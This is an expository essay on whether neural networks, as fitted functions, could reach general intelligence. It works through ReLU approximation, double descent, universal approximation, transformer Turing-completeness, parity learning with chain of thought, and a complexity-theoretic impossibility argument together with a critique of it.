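# Can curve fitting produce general intelligence? The argument over what machine learning is

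## What it means to fit a curve, and what a neural network fits

Curve fitting means choosing the parameters of a function so that its outputs match given examples. An astronomer fits a curve when looking for the ellipse that best matches a planet's observed positions, and an economist does the same when drawing a straight line through plotted prices. Machine learning does this with much larger functions. Its main tool today is the neural network, a function with adjustable numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, which engineers set by fitting the function to data. This is why people call the whole field "curve fitting", usually as a criticism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl said in 2018 that the achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting. The underlying argument is about whether a system made this way could be generally intelligent, meaning able to learn and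 carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as people do.

### From a straight line to a network

The function f(x) = wx + b is a straight line with two parameters, w and b. Suppose we want to fit it to three examples, with outputs of 1 at x = 0, 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2. If w and b both start at zero, the line gives 0 everywhere. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the average of the squared gaps, which here is (1 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 11.7.

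Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It calculates how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes (the derivative), then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For this line the derivatives are about −8.7 for w and −6 for b. A step of one tenth of those amounts gives w = 0.87 and b = 0.6, and the loss falls to 3.2. Further steps bring the line closer to w = 2 and b = 1, where the loss is zero.

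Engineers fit a neural network the same way. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write the network as f(x; θ), where θ is the long list of parameters. Engineers first fill θ with random numbers, then adjust it until the function comes as close as possible to a target function, which they know only through examples. A family of functions that can be adjusted this way is called a function approximator.

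A neural network fits a function of a different shape. It consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the two operations together make an affine map), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common one in textbooks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Plotted against a single input, one such unit is a flat line that turns into a ramp. Adding ramps together, or feeding them into further ramps, always gives straight segments joined at kinks. With two inputs the result is a surface of flat facets, like a cut gem, and with thousands of inputs it is the same kind of shape in more dimensions. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves the converse, that every continuous function made of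 finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network, though the theorem puts no tight limit on how large the network must be.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) trained a network of 697 parameters on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network reproduced the landscape as a patchwork of small planes. He concludes that, taken literally, neural networks are sophisticated curve fitters.

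### Squaring a number with four straight pieces

Suppose the target is x², and only inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Cut the interval into four equal parts and join the true values at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 by straight lines. Four ReLU units are enough:

f(x) = ¼·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(x − ¼) + ½·ReLU(x − ½) + ½·ReLU(x − ¾)

The first unit gives the curve a slope of ¼, and each later unit adds ½ to the slope once x passes its threshold. The fit is worst halfway along each piece, where the line lies 1/64 (about 0.016) above the parabola.

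| Input x | True x² | Fitted curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0156 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.75 | 83.25 |

There are no kinks past x = 1, so the last piece continues indefinitely with a slope of 1¾. At x = 3 it gives 4.5, half the correct value of 9.

Adding pieces can make the fit inside the interval as accurate as we like. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that 2^m equal pieces leave a largest error of 2^(−2m−2), so doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to a quarter. He also found a way to produce them with few parameters. Let g be a "tooth" that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 across the interval. Repeatedly applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time, and subtracting these sawtooth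 curves from x in shrinking amounts (a quarter of the first, a sixteenth of the second, and so on) produces exactly the piecewise-linear approximation to x². Ten rounds give 1,024 pieces and an error of about one four-millionth. Depth helps here because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while the number of parameters grows only in proportion to it, as *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

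None of this helps at x = 3. With two rounds, Yarotsky's network produces the same four pieces between 0 and 1 as the formula above, so no amount of data from that interval could distinguish the two networks. At x = 3, though, all its teeth are zero and only the leading x remains, so it gives 3 where the other network gives 4.5. Training examples are drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution. Outside the range it covers, the output depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the examples equally well.

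Networks trained by gradient descent behave much like those constructed by hand. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that ReLU networks become linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, and proves this for two-layer networks. They therefore extrapolate straight-line targets well and most curved targets badly. The result does not automatically apply to the smoother units that engineers often use now. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the shape of a single GELU-type unit suggested that a network's output would flatten out on one side, but the measured output kept growing in magnitude on both. The objection that networks only interpolate concerns how much this behavior matters for real tasks.

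### Why large networks should have overfitted

A fitted curve can also go wrong inside the training range. A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements of a smooth quantity, but it may swing wildly between them because it has fitted the noise. This is called overfitting. Its opposite is generalisation, which means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not among the training examples. John von Neumann is supposed to have joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. His point was that a close fit means little when the function is very flexible.

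Statistical learning theory made the worry precise, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. We can compute a function's error rate on the training sample, but not its true error rate on new cases from the same distribution. The central theorem is that a guarantee that the two rates are close for every function the learner might pick exists if and only if the family of functions has finite capacity (roughly, a limited ability to fit arbitrary data). The guarantee weakens as capacity grows. A network's capacity rises with its number of weights, so the guarantee is useless for a network with far more weights than training examples.

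Textbooks often treated a missing guarantee as a prediction of failure, which it is not. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard text as saying that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this worry directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced the labels with random ones, so there was no pattern to learn. An image network called Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the same network again reached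 100% in training and scored 85.75% on new pictures. The network was large enough to memorise the data, but with true labels it still learned patterns that mostly held for new pictures.

Their results also include a plainer network, with slightly more parameters and nothing in its design specific to images. It too fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on new pictures, more than thirty points below the first network. Inductive bias can explain that gap, but capacity cannot, because the two networks are about the same size and both could memorise all the training labels.

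Another surprise was the effect of a network's size. Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a simple kind of network and varied the number of adjustable features. The error on new images first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, to a peak at 10,000 features, where the function could only just fit every example and was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error dropped again, below its earlier low. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found this pattern, called double descent, in modern deep networks too, both as the network grew and as training went on.

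Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that when a family of curves is barely large enough to fit the data, hardly any of its members do, and those that do are contorted. A much larger family contains many perfect fits, and the fitting procedure can produce a smooth one. In their demonstration with ten data points, going from 40 ReLU features to 4,000 cut the overall size of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159, and the curve became visibly smoother. Even a polynomial can show the effect. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows a degree-1,000 polynomial that, when fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and stays close to the true curve in between.

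Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not show up when researchers measure how language models improve with size, probably because ordinary training practice smooths the peak away. Unlike Inception on CIFAR10, language models also usually have too much training data to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the storage capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.64 bits per parameter, or roughly 455 megabytes for a billion parameters. Once the data exceed that capacity, the models begin to learn reusable patterns instead of particular passages. They still store some text word for word, and attackers have extracted it, but they cannot be only giant lookup tables.

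Why the fits come out well is still in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the fuss is overdone. Simple linear models show the same effects, he notes, and older theory covers them if one stops counting which functions a family contains and asks which ones it favours. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term: it can bend as much as the data require and otherwise stays nearly straight. The theorem he relies on says that, for errors between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

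true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples and P(h) is the weight given to the function h before seeing any of them. Functions that were favoured in advance get a tight bound, however large the family.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this kind rely on "simplicity" without justification, because no theorem ties the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the function. The two positions seem closer than they sound. Wilson's bound holds for any weighting fixed beforehand, whether or not it favours functions a person would call simple. But it cannot explain why the functions that networks favour should also fit photographs or English prose. That fit seems to be a fact about the world as much as about mathematics.

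### From next-token probabilities to a system that acts

A language model is a fitted function too. It takes a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The examples come from existing text, where the desired output is the token that actually came next. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The networks inside current models multiply signals together and use smooth units, so "piecewise linear" describes them only loosely, but the fitting works as it did for the line.

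A next-token predictor is a function that outputs only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a short ordinary program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. The model can also use this loop to produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer and that become part of its input.

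In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own examples by trying things, and it receives a score instead of desired outputs. In 2024 the blogger Zack Davis published a deadpan essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, which explains the 2013 work on Atari games in these terms. An older method, Q-learning, kept a table with an estimated value for each pair of situation and action, and corrected the estimates as results came in. In a game like Pong, the situation is a set of continuously varying positions and velocities, so exactly the same situation almost never occurs twice. The 2013 researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which could apply experience from one situation to similar ones. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value then gives a policy, a function from what an agent has observed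 to what it does next.

A system can include much more than its fitted part, as the Go program AlphaGo shows. As Davis describes it, one network estimates good moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search algorithm uses both to look ahead. The moves the search selects then become training examples for the first network. Language-model agents are built similarly. The network runs in a loop, with a store of notes that persists between runs and tools such as a web browser or a calculator, whose results are added to the text the network reads.

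The parabola shows why we should distinguish a network from the system that contains it. A small program could halve any input larger than 1 until it is no larger than 1, apply the four-piece curve, and multiply the result by 4 once for each halving. An input of 3 becomes 1.5 and then 0.75. The curve gives 0.5625, and multiplying by 4 twice gives 9. The fitted curve is still as inaccurate at x = 3 as before, but the program gets the right answer there and stays within about 4% for every input above 1. It works largely because the programmer knew that doubling a number quadruples its square. So a limit proved for a network in a single pass may not apply to the system around it, and the system's success may have little to do with the fitting.

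Hardly anyone in this debate denies that a neural network is a fitted function. Davis insists on it, and adds that functions are so broad a category that he cannot rule out one that implements an agent. Freeborn accepts the description as literally true and argues that networks often achieve a real, though fractured, understanding of what they model. People disagree about whether a function fitted to data, alone or inside a larger system, can do everything that general intelligence requires. They also disagree about calling a network "merely" a fitted function. Roberts and Yaida observe that we know completely how a network computes its output at a low level, but that it is hard to see why it computes one particular function rather than another. People who say "merely a curve fitter" assume that knowing how the network computes its output settles what we might find by learning why it computes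 that function.

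## The case that function approximation is enough in principle

The case for curve fitting starts from the observation that an agent's behaviour is itself a function. Suppose a player must find a hidden whole number from 1 to 100 and hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A sensible player guesses 50 first, then 75 after "higher", then 62 after "higher, lower". A single fixed function from the replies so far to the next guess describes this play. As the player learns, the history of replies grows but the function stays the same. The same description fits an agent that learns over decades, and if the agent acts partly at random, we can add coin flips to the input.

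The argument then needs four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour is a function from its history to its actions.
2. For at least one generally intelligent agent, a computer program could calculate that function.
3. A function approximator, alone or run in a loop, can represent any function that a program can calculate.
4. Training can find the right parameters from data that people can obtain.

If all four hold, fitting a function to data can by itself produce a system that behaves as that agent does. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) similarly concludes that if some program can achieve general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor trained on the right data could in theory achieve it too.

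The first premise assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its world, which is harder to draw when the agent is part of that world. The premise about programs relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any mechanical procedure. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) argue in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that anyone who accepts that a computer can reason must accept that every universal computer can. Someone who thinks that human thought depends on uncomputable physics will reject the premise, but that objection applies to all software, not just to systems built by curve fitting.

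Computability alone is too weak a condition to be useful, though. An agent that makes a thousand yes-or-no observations has about 10³⁰¹ possible histories. A table listing an action for each one would make the agent's behaviour trivially computable, but no one could build it. The argument therefore requires a program that runs in a reasonable time and an approximator of reasonable size.

### The universal approximation theorem

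The best-known support for the premise about representation is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Each unit applies a sigmoidal function σ, which approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. The whole network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

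where x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, each y is a list of n weights, and the α's and θ's are single numbers. The theorem is that for every continuous function f of such inputs, and every margin ε > 0, there is some number of units N and some choice of parameters for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x.

Cybenko's proof assumes, for contradiction, that sums of this kind cannot get close to some continuous function. By a standard theorem of analysis, the points of the input space can then be given positive and negative weights, not all zero, so that the weighted total of every possible unit's output is zero. A very steep sigmoid is almost a step, with 1 on one side of a flat cut through the space and 0 on the other, so the weights would have to cancel out on each side of every possible cut. Cybenko showed that only weights of zero everywhere can do that.

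The theorem requires the target function to be continuous. A function that sorts inputs into classes jumps at the borders, so a continuous network must get some points there wrong, although Cybenko proved that the misclassified share can be as small as we like. The theorem also requires the inputs to come from a compact (closed and bounded) region. The four-piece parabola, which went badly wrong at 3, shows why. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. It proves only that good parameters exist, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that gradient descent may never reach them.

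The theorem does not depend on sigmoids. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) recounts that two other groups independently proved versions of it in 1989, and that the general version covers any continuous unit that is not a polynomial. Polynomial units fail because adding quadratics, for instance, never gives anything beyond a quadratic. But if their degree can grow without limit, polynomials are universal approximators too, by the older Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Because polynomials share this property, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats universal approximation as a baseline. It rules out one way networks might have been hopeless, but it cannot explain why they succeed at tasks where polynomials do not.

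### One pass through the network, and many

Cybenko's network takes a fixed number of inputs, while an agent's history keeps growing. Current language models mostly use the transformer design, which can read texts of different lengths but passes each one through the same fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps can each use the result of the last. A wider network can do more calculations at once, but extra width may not help with a calculation that needs a thousand such steps.

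This limit corresponds roughly to the complexity class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates can solve, where each gate takes a weighted vote of its inputs. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results for transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them inside this class. Theorists generally suspect, but have not proved, that many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside TC⁰.

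Running the network in a loop changes this, because the number of dependent steps then grows with the length of the text. According to the survey, transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the chain of thought.

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that sits on one square, and a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule gives a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes a transformer that simulates one step of such a machine with each token it writes. Each token records the state entered, the symbol written and the direction moved, rather than the whole tape, so the transformer reconstructs the symbol on the current square from the earlier tokens.

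Later constructions need only simple transformers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses weights with only three possible values, although the number of layers grows slowly, with the logarithm of the running time. The transformer in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) has one layer and one attention head (the part that looks back at earlier tokens). For longer inputs, the only change to the transformer is in how it encodes the distance between tokens. Its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once, still has to grow with the memory that the computation needs. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), this design can be slow because each simulated step may take as many tokens as the machine has squares of memory in use.

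A real model has a finite context window, so it is not strictly a Turing machine, but the same is true of any computer with finite memory. More importantly, mathematicians chose the weights in all these constructions. The results show only that suitable weights exist for running programs, as Cybenko's theorem showed for approximating continuous functions.

### Parity in one step and in several

Malach added training to the argument, with parity as his main example. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 101101 has four ones, so its parity is 0. Changing any single bit flips the parity.

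The simplest kind of next-token predictor is linear. It multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and writes 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 if not. It cannot compute parity, even for two bits, in a single step. The inputs 01 and 10 should both give 1, so w₂ + b and w₁ + b must each be at least zero, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The input 00 should give 0, so b must be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than zero, and the predictor wrongly writes 1 for the input 11.

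If the same predictor can write intermediate tokens, it can succeed by counting in binary. Let S be the number of ones in a string of up to seven bits. The predictor writes three tokens:

- t₁ is 1 if S is at least 4.
- t₂ is 1 if S − 4t₁ is at least 2.
- t₃ is 1 if S − 4t₁ − 2t₂ is at least 1.

For 101101, which has four 1s, the tokens are 1, 0, 0, which is four in binary, and the last digit is the parity. Every test is linear in the input bits and the tokens already written. Ten tokens are enough for strings of up to 1,023 bits. The loop makes this possible because the predictor rounds each total to 0 or 1 before reusing it, and rounding is not linear.

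Malach proved a general version. If a Turing machine can compute a function in T steps, a circuit of threshold gates can compute it too, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with T. Each gate is a linear test like those above, so a linear predictor can write one gate's output per token until it reaches the answer. Training is also feasible, because efficient methods for learning linear classifiers have existed for decades. If the predictor learns each token with an error rate below ε/N, the chance of any mistake in a chain of N tokens stays below ε. So for every function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor can learn a good approximation.

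The theorem depends on very detailed training data. Every example must include the whole chain of intermediate tokens as well as the question and answer. In the proof, the examples come from a linear model that already simulates the target machine. The predictor also has separate weights for every position in the chain and handles inputs of only one fixed size. The theorem therefore shows that training can copy a program when the data includes its intermediate steps, but not that training can discover a program from its results alone. Malach acknowledges that such detailed data may be costly or even impossible to get.

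Parity shows how much intermediate results can help a learner. In the usual learning problem, the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, and the learner has to find that subset. Gradient descent and related methods, given only strings and final answers, can need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ for n bits. (If the answers contain no errors, a learner can find the subset by solving linear equations, so noisy parity is the harder case for learning in general.) If the training data also includes a chain of intermediate results, like the binary count, the problem becomes a few easy linear ones.

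Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its length complexity, and shows that we can trade it against the difficulty of learning each step. Suppose that each new token may be the parity of up to k earlier ones. With k = 2, the predictor can keep a running parity, and for 101101 it writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A larger k makes the chain shorter, but leaves many more possible groups to search through at each step. For the parity of 100 bits, the numbers are:

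| Most tokens combined in one step | Tokens written | Possible groups for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | about 5,000 |
| 10 | 11 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Malach also tested simple predictors in practice. A linear model with about 162 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, often wrote grammatical sentences, though its stories tended to wander. GPT-4 gave its plots an average score of 5.2, against 6.9 for a transformer with 33 million parameters. In a second test, a plain network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers, getting 96.9% of answers exactly right on pairs it had not seen. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier study, but the comparison is uneven because Malach's training examples spelled out the multiplication algorithm digit by digit. The result does show that training on detailed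 steps can make up for a very simple network.

### Why universality is cheap

All these transformers had weights chosen for the purpose. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked instead whether an existing commercial model could act as a universal computer, one that can run any program.

Their method uses a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, their version finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol, each step moves that symbol to the end, so the string rotates. With suitable rules, the system can carry marks around the string that act as the head and state of a Turing machine.

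Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put all the rules into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, switched off the randomness in its output, and tested it on all 2,027 cases. It got every one right. Since no other case can arise when the system runs, the check amounts to a proof that the prompted model can run any program.

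They describe the model as unaided because, unlike in an earlier construction, no outside program interprets its output or manages a separate memory. Something still has to store a string of unlimited length, feed the model two symbols at a time from the front and attach its reply to the end. Chatbots don't normally generate text this way. The model itself only looks up pairs in a list it is given. The procedure is also slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one square to the right takes about 980,000 calls to the model.

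One of their corollaries shows that the model can be very simple. A 4-gram model, which is just a table for predicting a word from the three before it, can simulate any Turing machine under the same procedure.

In January 2026 Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the demonstration on Llama 4, a model whose weights are public, using a smaller system of 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't use a prompt in English, so they kept its weights fixed and trained a codebook, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers for the network to take as input and turns the network's output back into symbols. They tested three designs with 30 random starts each. Once the lists were 64 numbers long, every run found a codebook with which the network applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

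This experiment still involved fitting, but it fitted the codebook of symbols instead of the network. The codebook has about 250 symbols with 64 numbers each, or about 16,000 numbers to fit, and its training used every rule. The codebook would not have been enough by itself, because it encodes symbols one at a time, and the random network had to combine each pair.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not give a language model its power to compute but makes that power easier to use, a quality they call programmability. This seems right, but they also argue that when language models fail tests of planning or reasoning, the reason is that no one has found the right prompt, not that the models have inherent computational limits. The same argument implies that a random network fails an arithmetic exam only because no one has found its codebook. A suitable prompt or codebook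 may have to contain the whole solution method, in which case the person who wrote it did the work that required intelligence.

Universality does not distinguish an intelligent system from an untrained one, or from a table of word frequencies. It is an answer to critics who claim that some computations are impossible for a next-token predictor however we run it, but it is no reason to expect a particular model to carry out those computations when asked in plain English.

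### How large the network has to be

The argument also needs a network of manageable size, which the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee. One simple way to approximate a function is to divide the range of each input into ten parts and store one value for each cell of the resulting grid. The number of cells then grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Two inputs need 100 cells, ten inputs need ten billion, and a small photograph from CIFAR10, which has 3,072 inputs, would need 10^3072.

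Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target function is compositionally sparse. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if we can build it from smaller functions that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables, and the number of these functions grows only polynomially with d. For example, the parity of 100 bits depends on all 100, but we can build it from 99 functions of two bits each.

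For functions of this kind with d inputs, they cite a result that a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters to reach an error of ε, while a deep network with the same structure as the function needs on the order of dε⁻². With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network may need 10¹⁰⁰ parameters and the deep one 10,000.

They then prove that every efficiently computable function has the property, where "efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. They do this by translating the computation into a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, each taking only a few inputs. The gates are the smaller functions. A deep network can devote a small block of units to each gate, so its total size also grows only polynomially.

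The proof is close to a restatement, since an efficient computation is a manageable number of simple steps. But it is enough to show that if a program that runs in a reasonable time could behave intelligently, a network that behaves the same way does not have to be astronomically large. Polynomial growth can still mean a very big network, and the result assumes that the network's connections follow the structure of the function, which no one knows in advance for tasks like conversation.

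### What training would have to find

Together, these results show that limited expressive power is not an obstacle. If some feasible program would be generally intelligent, so would some feasible network run in a loop with enough memory. Danhofer and colleagues state that compositional sparsity does not settle whether training could find that network from obtainable data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone.

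Their positive result resembles Malach's: a learner can acquire any such function if it has training data for each of the small functions that make it up. They suggest that ordinary text may supply much of this data, because people write down intermediate results as well as conclusions. Textbooks contain worked solutions, but writers leave out many steps, and no one can write down the steps for skills like recognising a face. Lewandowski and colleagues point to another source, reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought, which requires checking only the answer. No one has to write the chain, but Malach's theorem does not cover this method, because the theorem assumes a correct chain for every example.

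Learners also do not always need help with the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues discuss staircase functions, in which simple parts lead up to complicated ones, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is +1 or −1. A learner can notice that x₁ matters on its own, then that x₂ matters in combination with it, and then x₃. Researchers have proved that specialised deep networks, trained one layer at a time, can learn such functions efficiently from inputs and outputs. In the same notation, the parity of three bits is x₁x₂x₃ alone. It has no simpler terms to learn first, so a learner gets no sign of progress until it has found all three inputs at once. The premise about training is much more plausible if the abilities that make up general intelligence are mostly like staircases. Danhofer and colleagues say it is still an open question which functions networks can learn and how much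 help with the intermediate steps they need.

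## Claimed proofs that learning from data cannot get there

Two recent papers claim to prove that a suitable network, even if one exists, is impossible to train. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that finding the right function would take an astronomical amount of computation, even with perfect data. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the data can never be good enough, because human life does not follow a fixed distribution. If either argument is sound, the premise about training is false, and the rest of the case for curve fitting hardly matters.

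### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find such a program by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can repeatedly sample pairs of situations and human behaviours, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If the task is infeasible even then, they reason, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who train on text scraped from the internet.

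They call the task AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has a way of sampling from a distribution D and a limit K on the length of the program. The task is to find, with non-negligible probability, a program A within that limit for which

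Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a blind guess would do so, and ε(n) is a non-negligible margin, which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. This requirement is very weak. With d = 3 and situations of 100 bits, beating blind guessing by one in a million would be enough.

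The Ingenia theorem is that no method can solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Its proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. Here we can sample n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and we have a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most k gives the right label every time.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

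With c = ½, the extra margin in the second case is about one in a thousand for strings of 100 bits and about one in 10³⁰ for strings of 10,000 bits, so the programs there do barely better than guessing. Telling which case we are in is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart, according to a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that van Rooij and colleagues rely on. This means that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge class of problems for which theorists believe none exist.

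Now suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run M on samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance distribution, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K = k.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
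4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

M must eventually return a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, and it never will if none exists. The testing and repeating take only polynomial time, so an efficient M would let us solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They also apply the result to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They rule out building a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to learn the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to learn the whole.

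### Which distribution the proof covers

The mathematics holds for the formal problem, but Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the formal problem is not about people. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the proof it is any distribution that an efficient program could sample from. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the artificial distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 1 gives nothing useful and no contradiction follows.

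If we require M to work on every such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no efficient method learns every efficiently computable function. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s, and Danhofer and colleagues, who are on the optimistic side, say the same.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof doesn't depend on what the situations and behaviours are, so it would also "prove" that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although networks have done it since 2012. Even if ImageNet is a hard problem that networks were lucky to solve, the same substitution works for telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is certainly easy.

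This resembles the familiar mistake of assuming that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because SAT is hard in general. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true by some assignment of true or false to its variables. It is NP-complete, so theorists expect no efficient method to work on every formula. But an efficient method exists for formulas whose clauses each contain only two variables, so we have to look at a formula's structure to judge how hard it is. Human behaviour is likewise one particular distribution, and it has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and photographs show objects with parts.

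Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they made Ingenia's task so easy. Guerzhoy replies that they made it easier in some ways (clean data, a low standard for success) but possibly much harder in another, by requiring success on distributions that have nothing to do with people, so the result is not a lower bound.

The low bar causes a further problem. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are typed replies. A person might answer "I don't know" to nearly any question, so a program that always prints it picks a member of B_s almost every time, while blind guessing would almost always print gibberish. This one-line program therefore solves AI-by-Learning for human conversation, as the problem is formally stated, yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail even this standard. They could tighten the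 definition of human-like behaviour to exclude the program, but they would then need a new proof for the tighter definition.

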